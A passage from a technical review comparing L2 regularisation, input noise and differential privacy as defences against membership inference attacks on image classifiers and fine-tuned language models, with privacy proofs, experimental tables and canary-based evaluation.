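$$\Delta = \max\|w - w'\|_2 \le \frac{2L}{n\lambda}$$

With 10,000 records, λ = 0.01 and L = 1, one record can move the weights by at most 0.02. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the older formula for the Gaussian mechanism requires noise with a standard deviation of about 0.10 on each weight, while the exact calculation requires only about 0.07. If a record's feature vector has length 1, this adds normally distributed noise with the same standard deviation to its score, however many weights the model has. The last column of the table gives the chance that the noise turns a correct answer with a score of 2, or 88% confidence, into a wrong one.

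| Records | λ | Sensitivity | Noise for ε ≈ 1 | Chance of flipping a score of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.07 | practically 0 |
| 50,000 | 0.0005 | 0.08 | 0.30 | practically 0 |
| 50,000 | 0.000001 | 40 | 148 | 49.5% |

In the last row, the noise swamps the model because the penalty is so weak that the formula allows one record to move the weights by 40. The proof has to cover that case even if no real record would move them that far.

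A strong penalty reduces the accuracy lost to noise, but it can also lower accuracy directly by holding the weights too close to zero. Owners usually choose λ by trying several values, which uses the private data again. To address this, Chaudhuri and colleagues train a model with each value on a separate part of the data, then choose among the models at random, with odds that favour the ones that make fewer mistakes. This needs considerably more data.

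Their own noise is a non-Gaussian vector with a random direction and a length that follows a distribution scaled to 2/(nλε), which gives a guarantee with δ = 0. For a model with 100 weights, 10,000 records and λ = 0.01, the vector's average length at ε = 1 is 2. The Gaussian noise has a length of about 0.74, but its guarantee has a small nonzero δ.

### One record at x = 100

The assumption that no gradient is longer than L is easy to skip over, and it does much of the work. Consider ridge regression on a single feature. There are 999 records at x = 1 and one at x = 100. Let Λ be the total penalty, so that the model minimises the sum of squared errors plus Λw². The best slope and the leverage h of a record are

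$$w = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2 + \Lambda} \qquad h_i = \frac{x_i^2}{\sum_i x_i^2 + \Lambda}$$

A record's leverage h is how far the model's prediction for it moves when its own answer y changes by 1. In linear regression, with or without a fixed penalty, training on a record multiplies the model's error on it by 1 − h. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) uses this identity to link leverage to a record's exposure.

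| Total penalty Λ | Leverage of the outlier | Slope, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.909 | 100% |
| 100 | 0.901 | 99% |
| 10,999 | 0.455 | 50% |
| 89,001 | 0.100 | 11% |

Suppose a model trained without the outlier misses its answer by 10. A model trained with it misses by 0.91 with no penalty and by 0.99 with a penalty of 100, so an attacker who looks at the error can easily tell in either case whether the outlier was in the training data. For one of the ordinary records, training reduces an error of 10 only to 9.999. The penalty has little effect on the outlier because Λ is added to the sum of the squared features, which is already 10,999, of which the outlier contributes 10,000. A penalty large enough to reduce the outlier's leverage to 0.1 would cut the slope by 89%.

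No L2 penalty alone gives this model a finite sensitivity. With Λ = 100, changing the outlier's answer from 100 to 10,000 moves the slope by 89, and a bigger change would move it further. The gradient of the squared error grows with both the feature and the error, so it has no upper bound L until the owner limits both.

Limiting the feature does what the penalty couldn't. If the owner caps the length of every feature at 1, the outlier's leverage falls from 0.909 to 0.001 with no penalty. A proof would also need limits on the answers and the slope. Logistic regression is simpler because its gradient is never longer than the feature vector. With 1,000 records and λ = 0.1, allowing features of length up to 100 gives a sensitivity of 2, while limiting them to 1 gives 0.02. The owner must choose the limit without looking at the private data, as with the clipping bound, and the model will fit the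 shortened records less well.

*Parameters or Privacy* (2022) proved that a ridge penalty increases the best attacker's advantage in linear regression on Gaussian data with far more weights than records. The penalty makes the model's outputs less variable on both members and non-members, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart.

### Putting the noise in the objective

Chaudhuri and colleagues' second method adds the noise before training. The owner draws a random vector b, adds the term b·w/n to the objective, and publishes the exact minimum. This noise moves the minimum less in directions where the data constrain the weights more strongly, so it tends to do less damage than noise added to the finished weights, which disturbs every direction equally. In their experiments on real data, the second method generally gave more accurate classifiers for the same ε.

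The proof works backwards from the published weights. The slope of the objective is zero at the minimum, so for any given data set exactly one noise vector b could have produced those weights. Replacing one record changes this b by a vector of length at most 2, and both values are nearly equally likely under the noise distribution.

Here the penalty also limits the proportion by which one record can change the objective's curvature, which affects how strongly the minimum responds to b. This change uses up 2 ln(1 + c/(nλ)) of the privacy budget, where c bounds the curvature of one record's loss and is 1/4 for logistic regression. With 10,000 records and λ = 0.01, this amounts to 0.005. With 50,000 records and λ = 0.000001, it is 3.6, more than the whole budget at ε = 1, so Chaudhuri and colleagues' algorithm raises the penalty to about 0.000018.

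Both methods assume that training reaches the exact minimum, but in practice it stops after some number of steps. Earlier fixes added a second round of noise to cover the difference. Watkins and Arora (2026), in *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives*, proved that the extra noise isn't necessary for penalised logistic regression and similar models, as long as training runs for enough steps. Their worked example has a million records with 10,000 features each, and λ is 0.01. After 1,500 steps on the full data, the model satisfies ε = 1 with δ below 0.0000001. Its expected loss, penalty included, is at most 0.059 above the best possible. For comparison, a model that always predicts 50–50 has a loss of 0.69. A more careful calculation gives the same privacy guarantee after 519 steps.

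Watkins and Arora also built an example in which the noise gives no protection. Training starts from a multiple of the noise vector instead of a fixed point. For a simple linear loss and one particular learning rate, the noise in the starting weights exactly cancels the noise in the objective. The program draws random numbers on every run but publishes the same weights every time for a given dataset, so δ is 1 again.

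*Quadratic Objective Perturbation* (2026) extends this family of methods by adding a random quadratic term, in effect an L2 penalty with random strengths in random directions. Its privacy comes from the random curvature rather than from a limit on gradient length. Watkins and Arora explain that the method still needs the records' gradients to be close to one another at one publicly known point.

### Noise at every step

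The accountant's total for DP-SGD bounds the privacy loss against an attacker who sees every update. If the owner publishes only the final model and the objective is strongly convex, that total can greatly overstate the privacy loss. Each step pulls the weights towards the minimum, which shrinks any difference one record made earlier, and then adds fresh noise.

Chourasia, Ye and Shokri (2021), in *Differential Privacy Dynamics of Langevin Diffusion and Noisy Gradient Descent*, turned this into a formula for training on the full data set at every step. They use Rényi differential privacy, which limits a kind of average of the privacy loss. It has an adjustable order α, and a limit for every α converts into an (ε, δ) pair. After K steps with learning rate η, their limit is

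$$\varepsilon_\alpha = \frac{\alpha S^2}{\lambda\sigma^2 n^2}\left(1 - e^{-\lambda\eta K/2}\right)$$

where S is the most that one record can change the sum of the gradients, and each step adds noise of scale σ√(2η). The bracket never exceeds 1, so the privacy loss levels off however long training lasts. Adding up the steps gives αS²ηK/(4σ²n²) instead, which grows forever. Chourasia and colleagues also found a case in which the true loss is at least a quarter of their limit at every step, so the formula can't be very loose in general.

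The paper plots the two limits for 5,000 records, S = 4, η = 0.02 and σ = 0.02. With λ = 1, after 10,000 steps, the ordinary total converts to ε = 2.0 at δ = 0.00001, and the new formula converts to ε = 0.27. Raising λ to 4 halves the new formula's ε to about 0.14.

A λ of 1 is a very strong penalty, though. With λ = 0.01 and everything else the same, the new limit is about a quarter higher than the ordinary total after 10,000 steps, and becomes lower only after roughly 16,000. Model owners who use a mild penalty and stop training early enough therefore gain nothing from this theorem.

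*Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Altschuler and Talwar, 2022) extended the result to small random batches and to losses that are convex but not strongly convex. Without strong convexity, the owner has to keep the weights inside a region of diameter D, and the privacy loss stops growing after about nD/(Lη) steps, which is how long two runs on neighbouring data sets would take to drift to opposite ends of the region. With 10,000 records, D = 10, L = 1 and η = 0.1, this is a million steps. A penalty of λ = 0.01 cuts the figure to about 1/(ηλ), or 1,000 steps, apart from logarithmic factors, and makes the bounded region unnecessary. The penalty adds the same term to the gradient whichever records are in the data, so it doesn't increase how much one record can change the gradient.

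*Mixing Times and Privacy Analysis for the Projected Langevin Algorithm* (2025) relaxes Altschuler and Talwar's smoothness assumption but still requires convex losses.

### What deep networks break

The loss of a neural network isn't convex, and a small L2 penalty doesn't make it convex. A model with one weight shows why this matters. Suppose its loss on every record is (w² − 1)²/4, which has two equally deep minima, at w = 1 and w = −1. One record's loss has an extra term that tilts the total loss slightly. If the term is +w, the minimum near −1 becomes the deeper one, and if it is −w, the minimum near 1 does.

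With a million records and λ = 0.0005, the formula 2L/(nλ) would limit the change in the weight from replacing that record to 0.004. But replacing it with its opposite moves the best weight from about −1 to about 1, a distance of 2, and having more records wouldn't reduce that distance. The penalty removes the second minimum only when λ reaches 1. The remaining minimum is then near w = 0, and the model has lost what it learned from the data.

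So the second row of the earlier table, with 50,000 records and the common weight decay of 0.0005, does not apply to an image classifier, however reasonable its noise looks. The other two assumptions also fail, because nothing limits the length of a network's gradients in advance and training stops well short of an exact minimum. Clipping limits the gradients' length but doesn't make the loss convex. Altschuler and Talwar point out that clipped gradients generally aren't the gradients of any convex loss, though models like logistic regression are an exception.

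Researchers have looked for a levelling-off in privacy loss that doesn't depend on convexity, with mixed results. *It's Our Loss* (2024) constructed a non-convex loss for which the final model leaks as much as the full record of every step, so no such result can hold for all losses. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024) found that hiding the steps gives no benefit in the worst case when batches are large relative to the noise. Hiding them may help when batches are small enough, but one record's influence never fades to zero as it does with convex losses.

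Positive results need other restrictions. Chien and Li (2024) proved in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness* that the privacy loss levels off if the owner confines the weights to a bounded region and the gradient doesn't change too abruptly, though it levels off later and at a higher value than in the convex case. *An Improved Privacy and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private SGD* (2025) also covers smooth non-convex losses.

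*Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge* (Asoodeh and Diaz, 2023) assumes neither convexity nor smoothness for training with clipped gradients in a bounded region. One of its examples confines the weights to a region 3 units across and adds noise of scale 1 to every weight at every step. The bound on δ at ε = 3 levels off at about 0.0014, but in a network with a million weights that much noise would wipe out everything learned from the data. With noise of scale 0.1, the bound levels off at almost exactly 1.

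Asoodeh and Diaz also tried replacing the bounded region with weight decay, which most owners would prefer. They got a valid limit, but couldn't establish whether it levels off as training continues.

Training with DP-SGD can still include weight decay. If the program shrinks the weights in a separate step after clipping, that step uses no private records, so it does not change ε. If the program instead adds the penalty to each record's gradient before clipping, the guarantee still holds, but the penalty takes up part of the clipping bound and leaves less room for what the model could learn from the record.

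## How the two defences compare on the same models, and what they cost

Most model owners will never attempt a privacy proof. They will choose a penalty strength or a noise scale and check that the model still works. They need to know how much protection each defence gives per point of accuracy lost, which requires testing both defences on the same models and data, against the same attacks.

### Eight regularisers on three sets of images

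The most direct comparison is in *On the Effectiveness of Regularization Against Membership Inference Attacks* (Kaya, Hong and Dumitraş, 2020), which tested eight regularisers, or techniques that discourage overfitting. Two were weight decay and Gaussian noise on the training images. The others were dropout, spatial dropout (which switches off whole feature maps instead of single units), early stopping, random cropping (which pads each image and cuts out a randomly placed window), label smoothing (which trains the model towards "90% cat" instead of "100% cat") and distillation (which trains a second model to copy the first one's softened probabilities).

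They trained small convolutional networks for 30 epochs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 greyscale pictures of clothes in ten classes. Then they ran two attacks. The loss-threshold attack used the model's average training loss as its threshold. The trained-classifier attack, which Salem and colleagues devised, assumes that the attacker knows whether some records were in the training data. The attacker trains a classifier on the model's output probabilities for those records, without using the correct class labels.

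For each regulariser, Kaya and colleagues searched for the strength that most weakened the loss-threshold attack while lowering the undefended model's accuracy by no more than 5%, then repeated the search with a 15% limit. They also recorded the strength that gave the best accuracy. The limits are relative, so for a model with 81.9% accuracy, the 15% limit allows a drop of about 12 points. The table converts the reported relative changes into plain accuracies and advantages.

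| Data | Defence | Accuracy | Loss-threshold advantage | Trained-classifier advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 81.9% | 35.8% | 18.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise, σ = 0.025 | 78.5% | 28.1% | 15.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise, σ = 0.05 | 72.8% | 19.7% | 10.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Weight decay, λ = 0.0005 | 82.7% | 29.7% | 25.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Weight decay, λ = 0.1 | 71.0% | 6.7% | 1.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | None | 92.6% | 9.6% | 8.3% |
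| Fashion-MNIST | Noise, σ = 0.025 | 91.8% | 3.2% | 2.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Noise, σ = 0.2 | 88.8% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Weight decay, λ = 0.01 | 91.2% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Weight decay, λ = 0.1 | 84.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 57.3% | 68.9% | 49.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Noise, σ = 0.025 | 53.6% | 57.4% | 41.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Weight decay, λ = 0.0005 | 55.9% | 55.9% | 63.2% |

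On CIFAR-10, weight decay gave a better trade-off between privacy and accuracy than noise. Noise of scale 0.05 cut the loss-threshold attack's advantage by 45% and lowered accuracy by 11% in relative terms. Weight decay of 0.1 cut the advantage by 81% and lowered accuracy by 13%. For each point of accuracy lost, the advantage fell by 1.8 points with noise and 2.7 points with weight decay.

Noise was competitive with weight decay on Fashion-MNIST, a much easier task than CIFAR-10. Noise at a scale of 0.025 removed two thirds of the loss-threshold advantage and lowered accuracy by less than one point, while weight decay of 0.01 removed 73% and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The outline of a shirt is still recognisable with a little noise, but telling a cat from a dog in a picture 32 pixels wide depends on finer detail, which is probably why noise reduces accuracy more on CIFAR-10.

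Neither defence helped much on CIFAR-100. Even with the 15% limit, the best noise setting cut the loss-threshold advantage by only 17% and the best weight decay by 19%. That weight decay was a mild 0.0005, so every stronger penalty tested either exceeded that limit or protected no better.

### When a regulariser helps the attacker

With weight decay at λ = 0.0005, the setting that made the CIFAR-10 model most accurate, the trained-classifier attack's advantage rose by 36%. On CIFAR-100 it rose by 27%. Kaya and colleagues count weight decay among the popular techniques that might expose their users to a serious privacy compromise.

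That goes a little too far, because an attacker can choose whichever attack works better. On CIFAR-10 the loss-threshold attack was stronger with or without the penalty, and its advantage fell from 35.8% to 29.7%. On CIFAR-100 the better of the two attacks had an advantage of 68.9% against the undefended model and 63.2% against the penalised one. So mild weight decay protected less than the loss-threshold column suggests, but it still reduced the advantage of the best attack tested.

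Label smoothing did clearer harm. On CIFAR-100 it raised accuracy by 5.9% in relative terms and weakened the loss-threshold attack, but the trained-classifier attack's advantage rose from 49.9% to 79%, higher than either attack achieved on the undefended model. Kaya and colleagues suspect that the model overfits to the smoothed labels and so gives smoother probabilities on members than on other images. Unlike a loss threshold, the trained classifier can detect that difference.

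Data augmentation, which trains a model on altered copies of each image, can backfire in a similar way. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) trained a network on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images plus copies shifted by a few pixels. Augmentation raised test accuracy from 49.7% to 58.7% and narrowed the generalisation gap, which weakened ordinary attacks. But a different attack queried the model with shifted copies of the target image and counted how many it labelled correctly. Because the model had memorised the shifted copies too, this attack did better than an ordinary confidence attack had done on the model trained without augmentation.

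### Cheaper protection from other techniques

Weight decay and noise both gave a worse trade-off between privacy and accuracy than the best of the eight regularisers. Random cropping on CIFAR-10 cut the loss-threshold advantage by 93% with a 3.7% relative loss of accuracy, and distillation cut it by 78% with a 2.4% loss. The cropping result may not hold against the shifted-copy attack, because Kaya and colleagues did not query their models with cropped copies. Stopping training after two of the 30 epochs did about as well as heavy weight decay, cutting the advantage by 84% with a 13.9% loss of accuracy.

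Early stopping also takes less computing to tune. Neither weight decay nor image noise slows training noticeably, but tuning λ or σ takes a full training run for each value tried. Saving the model after each epoch produces all the candidates for early stopping in a single run.

Tuning a regulariser for accuracy alone is unlikely to give much privacy. At each technique's most accurate setting, the loss-threshold advantage fell by an average of 40% on Fashion-MNIST, 22% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100.

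Kaya and colleagues also tried regularisers in pairs on CIFAR-100. Adding image noise of scale 0.01 to distillation barely increased the cut in the loss-threshold advantage, from 68.6% to 69.1%. Adding weight decay of 0.0005 instead raised the cut to 96.5%, but the model lost 49% of its accuracy, compared with only 2.4% when the same weight decay was used alone. A likely explanation is that distillation at a high temperature makes the gradients from the data much smaller, so a penalty that was mild relative to ordinary gradients overwhelms them.

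The Fashion-MNIST experiments also compared the regularisers with DP-SGD. At a noise multiplier of 0.1 (ε ≈ 3,000), DP-SGD reduced the loss-threshold advantage by 82% and accuracy by 4.1%. Plain image noise of scale 0.2 reduced the advantage by 81% with the same loss of accuracy. With stronger privacy, DP-SGD reduced the advantage by 90% at ε ≈ 200, with a 5.4% loss of accuracy, and by 93% at ε ≈ 0.15, with a 16.7% loss.

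Kaya and colleagues concluded that regularisation was the more practical choice against known attacks, and ranked heavy weight decay ahead of DP-SGD at ε ≈ 200. That ranking is shaky because weight decay left an advantage of 0.6%, compared with 1.0% for DP-SGD, but lost over three more points of accuracy. The 0.4-point gap is also smaller than the variation expected from chance, which is about 0.7 points because Fashion-MNIST has only 10,000 images outside the training set. This test can hardly distinguish defences that all keep the attack's advantage below 2%. Newer experiments would have to show whether better-tuned DP-SGD changes the ranking.

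### How far an image is from confidence

Kaya and colleagues doubted their own success figures, and built a second measure to check whether members still differed from non-members after the attacks failed. They call it distance-to-confident. It uses full access to the model's weights and works like this:

1. Find the model's median loss on its training images. Any image with a lower loss is in a "confident" region.
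2. Take an image outside those regions and change every pixel by up to 0.001 in the direction that lowers the loss.
3. Repeat, for at most 100 steps, until the loss falls below the median.
4. Record the largest change to any pixel, multiplied by 1,000, so that scores run from 1 to 100.

If the model treated members and non-members alike, both would be equally far from confidence on average. The gap is the difference between the two averages as a percentage of the non-members' average. In the undefended CIFAR-10 model, non-members averaged 2.2 and members 1.0, a gap of 55%. The next table gives the gap for the most protective setting within the 15% limit, with the loss-threshold advantage in brackets.

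| Defence | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% (9.6%) | 55% (35.8%) | 86% (68.9%) |
| Gaussian noise | 12% (1.2%) | 56% (19.7%) | 82% (57.4%) |
| Weight decay | 1% (0.6%) | 20% (6.7%) | 86% (55.9%) |

On CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise nearly halved the attack's advantage but left the distance gap unchanged. Kaya and colleagues suggest that the noise obscures where the model's confident regions lie without stopping it from overfitting. Heavy weight decay reduced both the advantage and the gap on the two easier data sets, which is better evidence that it removed some of the memorisation. On CIFAR-100, mild weight decay did not change the gap.

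The measure compares averages without their spread, so a gap of 56% doesn't translate into any particular attacker advantage. It is also coarse at the low end, because the smallest possible score is 1 and the members of the undefended CIFAR-10 model already average 1.0. Kaya and colleagues did not turn the measure into an attack, but they applied it to DP-SGD on Fashion-MNIST. The loss-threshold advantage there was already down to about 1% at ε ≈ 200, while the distance gap stayed large until ε fell below about 2, and then shrank.

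### Only 2,500 training images

An attack based on a related distance does work. Choquette-Choo and colleagues measured how far they had to move an image before the model changed its label. Members tend to sit further from the boundary between classes, so this distance helps identify them. The attack needs only the predicted labels, but takes about 2,500 queries per image. On undefended models it matched attacks that use the full probabilities.

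They then tested dropout, L1 and L2 penalties, transfer learning and DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 networks with 1.2 million weights and 2,500 training images. (An L1 penalty grows with the absolute size of the weights instead of their squares.) The networks overfit severely because they had so little data. Most of the defences left the simple label check at 60% accuracy or more, an advantage of at least 0.2. Only DP-SGD and an L2 penalty with λ of at least 1 consistently weakened the attacks, and both did so by making the model underfit, so that it could no longer learn the pattern in the data properly.

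The guarantees from DP-SGD were weak too, because ε had to exceed 100 to match the accuracy of undefended models. The best trade-off came from starting with a network trained on CIFAR-100 and adapting it with DP-SGD, which lost little accuracy. This treats the CIFAR-100 images as public, and a hospital may not have comparable public data. Without such data, dropout offered a better trade-off than the L2 penalty or DP-SGD.

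Choquette-Choo and colleagues also tested attacks on outlier images alone. They passed the images through a model of their own, compared the activations just before its final layer, and called an image an outlier if it had fewer than ten close neighbours. They set the cutoff so that 2% of images counted as outliers. Attacking only these images raised precision, the share of images identified as training data that really were, against most defences, but not against strong L2 regularisation or DP-SGD.

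This is the best evidence that a penalty can protect unusual records. It is compatible with the ridge regression example, in which a single record at x = 100 stayed exposed under any reasonable penalty. Pixels have a fixed range, so no image can be a hundred times larger than the rest, and λ ≥ 1 was not a reasonable penalty for this network, as its accuracy showed. However, the outliers are the images that were isolated according to one model, which aren't necessarily the ones most exposed to LiRA, and there are only 50 of them (2% of 2,500).

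*Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (Li and Zhang, 2020) independently reached nearly the same result with its own boundary attack. Against an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the attack's AUC was 0.87, compared with 0.71 for the label check. Li and Zhang also trained defended versions with λ of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, three strengths of L1 penalty and three noise levels of DP-Adam. Only the strongest setting of each defence reduced the leak, and those settings all significantly lowered the model's accuracy.

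### Why some papers call weight decay useless

Kaya and colleagues list weight decay among the ineffective mechanisms, while Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that strong L2 regularisation was one of only two defences that worked. These findings are consistent because they describe the effects of different strengths of L2 regularisation.

Most of the disagreement comes from differences in regularisation strength. In practice, weight decay is normally set to about 0.0005 or less, which slightly improves accuracy but barely protects against membership inference. The "undefended" models in Li, Li and Ribeiro's *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models* (2021) already include L2 regularisation and dropout, because nearly everyone uses them. These models averaged 99.4% accuracy on training data and 77.6% on new images for CIFAR-10, and 98.4% and 36.6% for CIFAR-100.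 The best attack had an advantage of about 0.31 on CIFAR-10 and 0.66 on CIFAR-100. (Li and colleagues define advantage as accuracy minus one half, so these figures are twice theirs.) A model owner considering L2 regularisation as a defence may find that the model already uses it.

They also showed that a model can lose much of its gap without losing test accuracy. Their method trains on blends of two images and adds a penalty when the model's outputs on training images differ from its outputs on held-out images. Across five CIFAR-10 networks, it cut the best attack's advantage from 0.32 to 0.15, while test accuracy fell from 77.6% to 77.5%. Weight decay of 0.1 gave a larger cut in the experiments of Kaya and colleagues, but it lowered accuracy by 11 points.

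The right λ also depends on the size of the data set. For convex models, keeping the 2L/(nλ) limit the same with a twentieth of the data takes twenty times the λ. By that formula, λ = 1 on 2,500 images corresponds to λ = 0.05 on 50,000, which falls between the 0.0005 that did little for Kaya and colleagues and the 0.1 that did a lot. The agreement may be partly luck, because neural networks don't obey the formula and Choquette-Choo and colleagues multiply λ by the length of the weight vector rather than by its square. Still, a λ copied from a model with plenty of data will probably be too weak for one with little.

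As Chandrinos and colleagues saw on MNIST, a model that hardly overfits gains little from the penalty. In their 2023 review, *SoK*, Dionysiou and Athanasopoulos cite earlier papers to warn that some regularisers may increase vulnerability, but they found no sign of this in their own tests. They trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 with λ from 0 to 0.1. Their attacker knew the membership of every record and trained a small network on the ResNet's output probabilities. The attack was right about 50% of the time at every λ, including zero.

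The accuracies they report show why, and also show that a penalty can lower accuracy without making membership harder to infer. With no penalty, the model scored 90.8% on training images and 90.3% on new ones, a gap of about half a point. At the heaviest penalty, λ = 0.1, it scored 53.9% and 50.0%. Accuracy on new images fell by 40 points and the gap widened to nearly four points, so an attacker who guessed that every correctly classified image was a training image would have done slightly better than with no penalty. Kaya and colleagues used the same λ on the same data set, with a different network and training recipe, and kept 71% accuracy.

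The choice of attack accounts for the rest. None of these papers reports a true positive rate at a low false positive rate, and most predate LiRA. An L2 penalty that looks strong against a loss-threshold attack may protect less against an attack tailored to each record, such as LiRA.

### Newer sweeps, including language models

Recent experiments mostly confirm the older curve. *AugMixCloak* (2025) tested weight decay from 0 to 0.01 on small image networks, with a finer search around the promising values, and found 0.003 most effective for CIFAR-10 and 0.001 for Fashion-MNIST. Chandrinos and colleagues also got their best comparison with private training at 0.003. At those strengths, most of the attack scores in *AugMixCloak* fell between 0.4 and 0.6, but these are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, and an F1 score of 0.5 does not always mean chance. *Membership Inference Attacks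 for Unseen Classes* found weight decay less effective than differential privacy on CIFAR-100.

Fewer recent studies have tested noise. *Convergence Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks under Gaussian Input Masking* varied multiplicative input noise from 0 to 1.8 on two CIFAR-10 networks trained for 20 to 120 epochs. Its attack, a logistic regression trained on a shadow model, is far weaker than LiRA. None of these recent studies varies both λ and σ on the same models against a strong attack, so Kaya and colleagues' comparison still has no modern replacement.

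*Empirical Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks on NLP Text Classifiers* (2026) tested L2 regularisation and early stopping on sentences from SST-2. Strengthening the L2 penalty on a logistic regression lowered the attacker's advantage from 0.170 to 0.133 and reduced accuracy by 1.9 points. Fine-tuning DistilBERT, a small language model, for two epochs instead of three lowered the advantage from 0.137 to 0.117 and changed accuracy by only 0.01 points, so early stopping again affected accuracy less.

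For language models, the question matters most in fine-tuning. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that attacks on large models' original training data are often ineffective, while fine-tuning leaves a much stronger trace because it uses far smaller data sets, often for several passes. *LoRA-Leak* compared weight decay with differentially private training on the same fine-tuned model, Llama-2. The private training adds Gaussian noise, so this directly compares a penalty with noise. The table covers a collection of news articles and a set of medical exam questions, and lower loss means a better model.

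| Defence | News: loss on new text | News: best attack AUC | Medical: loss on new text | Medical: best attack AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.098 | 0.765 | 0.950 | 0.775 |
| Weight decay, λ = 0.1 | 1.098 | 0.766 | 0.953 | 0.777 |
| Private training, ε = 10 | 1.223 | 0.539 | 1.090 | 0.527 |
| Private training, ε = 1 | 1.256 | 0.527 | 1.134 | 0.515 |
| Private training, ε = 0.1 | 1.969 | 0.531 | 1.473 | 0.516 |

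(The paper labels the loss columns "perplexity", but perplexity can't be below 1, so they are presumably its logarithm.)

Weight decay may have changed so little because the penalty barely shrinks the weights. *LoRA-Leak* used AdamW. At a learning rate of 0.0002, a common choice for LoRA, AdamW with λ = 0.1 shrinks the weights by 0.002% a step. Three passes over 10,000 records in batches of eight take 3,750 steps, so the total shrinkage would be about 7%. An owner would have to raise λ well beyond its usual range for the penalty to have much effect, and *LoRA-Leak* did not test values that high.

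Private training brought the attack close to chance on both data sets. At ε = 10, the model's perplexity on new text rose by about 13% for news and 15% for the medical questions. Going from ε = 10 to ε = 0.1 made the model far worse without clearly reducing AUC further. With 512 members and 512 non-members, the AUCs are uncertain by about 0.02 either way, so small differences between the private rows are not meaningful.

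Dropout fell between the other two defences. Switching off 95% of the units in the added weights at each step cut the best attack's AUC on the news data by 0.154, to about 0.61, while the model's performance stayed roughly stable.

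## What a failed attack does and does not show

Almost all the evidence for λ and σ so far comes from experiments in which strengthening the defence lowered an attack's score. A score near chance may mean that the model leaks little about who was in its training data. But the evaluator may also have averaged a few badly exposed people with thousands of safe ones, or used an attack that the defence disrupts without reducing the leak. Or a better, unpublished attack may exist. Aerni and colleagues designed a test that addresses the averaging and the disrupted attacks, but no experiment can rule out attacks that nobody has thought of.

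### A defence that betrays one person and passes

Aerni and colleagues invented a deliberately absurd defence called "name and shame" to show what averaging can hide. It throws the model away and publishes one number, which is 1 if a particular person's record was in the training data and 0 if it wasn't. This gives everyone perfect privacy except that person, who has none.

Suppose an evaluator attacks this defence on 50,000 records, half of them members. The best attacker gets the named person right and can only guess about the rest, so

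$$\text{TPR} \le \text{FPR} + \frac{1}{50{,}000}$$

Suppose an attack identifies one of 50,000 members with certainty and guesses at random on the rest. At a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%, its true positive rate (TPR) is at most 0.102%, which looks like chance. With 500,000 members it would be at most 0.1002%, so the defence scores better as the evaluator adds records, although the attack still identifies that person. Measuring TPR at a low FPR, as Carlini and colleagues recommend, doesn't solve the problem, because the TPR is still a share of all members.

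Real models expose some records far more than others. Aerni and colleagues measured this with 20,000 undefended CIFAR-10 models, each trained on a random half of the 50,000 training images. They used 64 as LiRA's shadow models and attacked the other 19,936. Each image was in the training data of about half the attacked models, so they could calculate a separate TPR and FPR for every image.

At an FPR of 0.1%, the attack identified 4% of all members, but for the most exposed image it was right 99.9% of the time. Highly exposed images included people labelled "truck", a boat on land and an aeroplane without wings. Exposure dropped quickly after these, and the attack's TPR across the 500 most exposed images was 63%.

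### Five hundred canaries

Measuring an FPR of 0.1% for one record takes thousands of models, because the evaluator has to see how often the attack wrongly labels that record a member when it wasn't in the training data. Hardly anyone can train 20,000 models to test a defence. Aerni and colleagues get the same information from 64 models by adding 500 canaries, which are records designed to be as vulnerable as the most vulnerable real ones.

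Each canary goes into the training data of a random half of the models, and the other 49,500 images go into all of them. The evaluator attacks each model in turn, using the remaining 63 as shadow models. This gives 32,000 guesses, 16,000 of them about non-members, so an FPR of 0.1% means 16 false positives.

For ordinary image classifiers, the canaries are pictures with random wrong labels. A model trained on a cat labelled "ship" tends to predict "ship", while a model that wasn't will predict "cat", so membership is easy to detect. Random labels also leave the canaries with no shared pattern for the model to learn. If the evaluator instead used 500 pictures of boats on land, the model would learn that boats can be on land, and no single picture would stand out. On undefended models, the results for mislabelled canaries closely matched those for the most exposed real image.

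Aerni and colleagues compared this setup with the usual random splits and found that it never gave higher leakage, even though the attacker's shadow models share 49,500 training images with the target, which might seem to give the attacker an advantage. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* also uses this method, with the same 500 canaries and 64 models, on three data sets.

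### Five defences under a fitting attack

Aerni and colleagues applied the method to five heuristic defences, which they tuned for privacy while keeping CIFAR-10 accuracy at 88% or more:

- HAMP trains a model to be less confident, then replaces its probabilities with random ones in the same order.
- RelaxLoss pushes the training loss back up whenever it falls below a set level.
- SELENA trains many models on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a final model to copy their answers. For each record, it copies only models that never trained on that record.
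- Self-supervised learning trains most of the network without labels. They tried two versions, SimCLR and MoCo.
- Data-free distillation trains the final model on synthetic images only.

The last two columns give the true positive rate at an FPR of 0.1%.

| Defence | Test accuracy | Standard LiRA, ordinary images | Adapted attack, canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 13.4% | 100.0% |
| HAMP | 88.3% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
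| RelaxLoss | 88.9% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | 93.1% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| SimCLR | 88.2% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| MoCo | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
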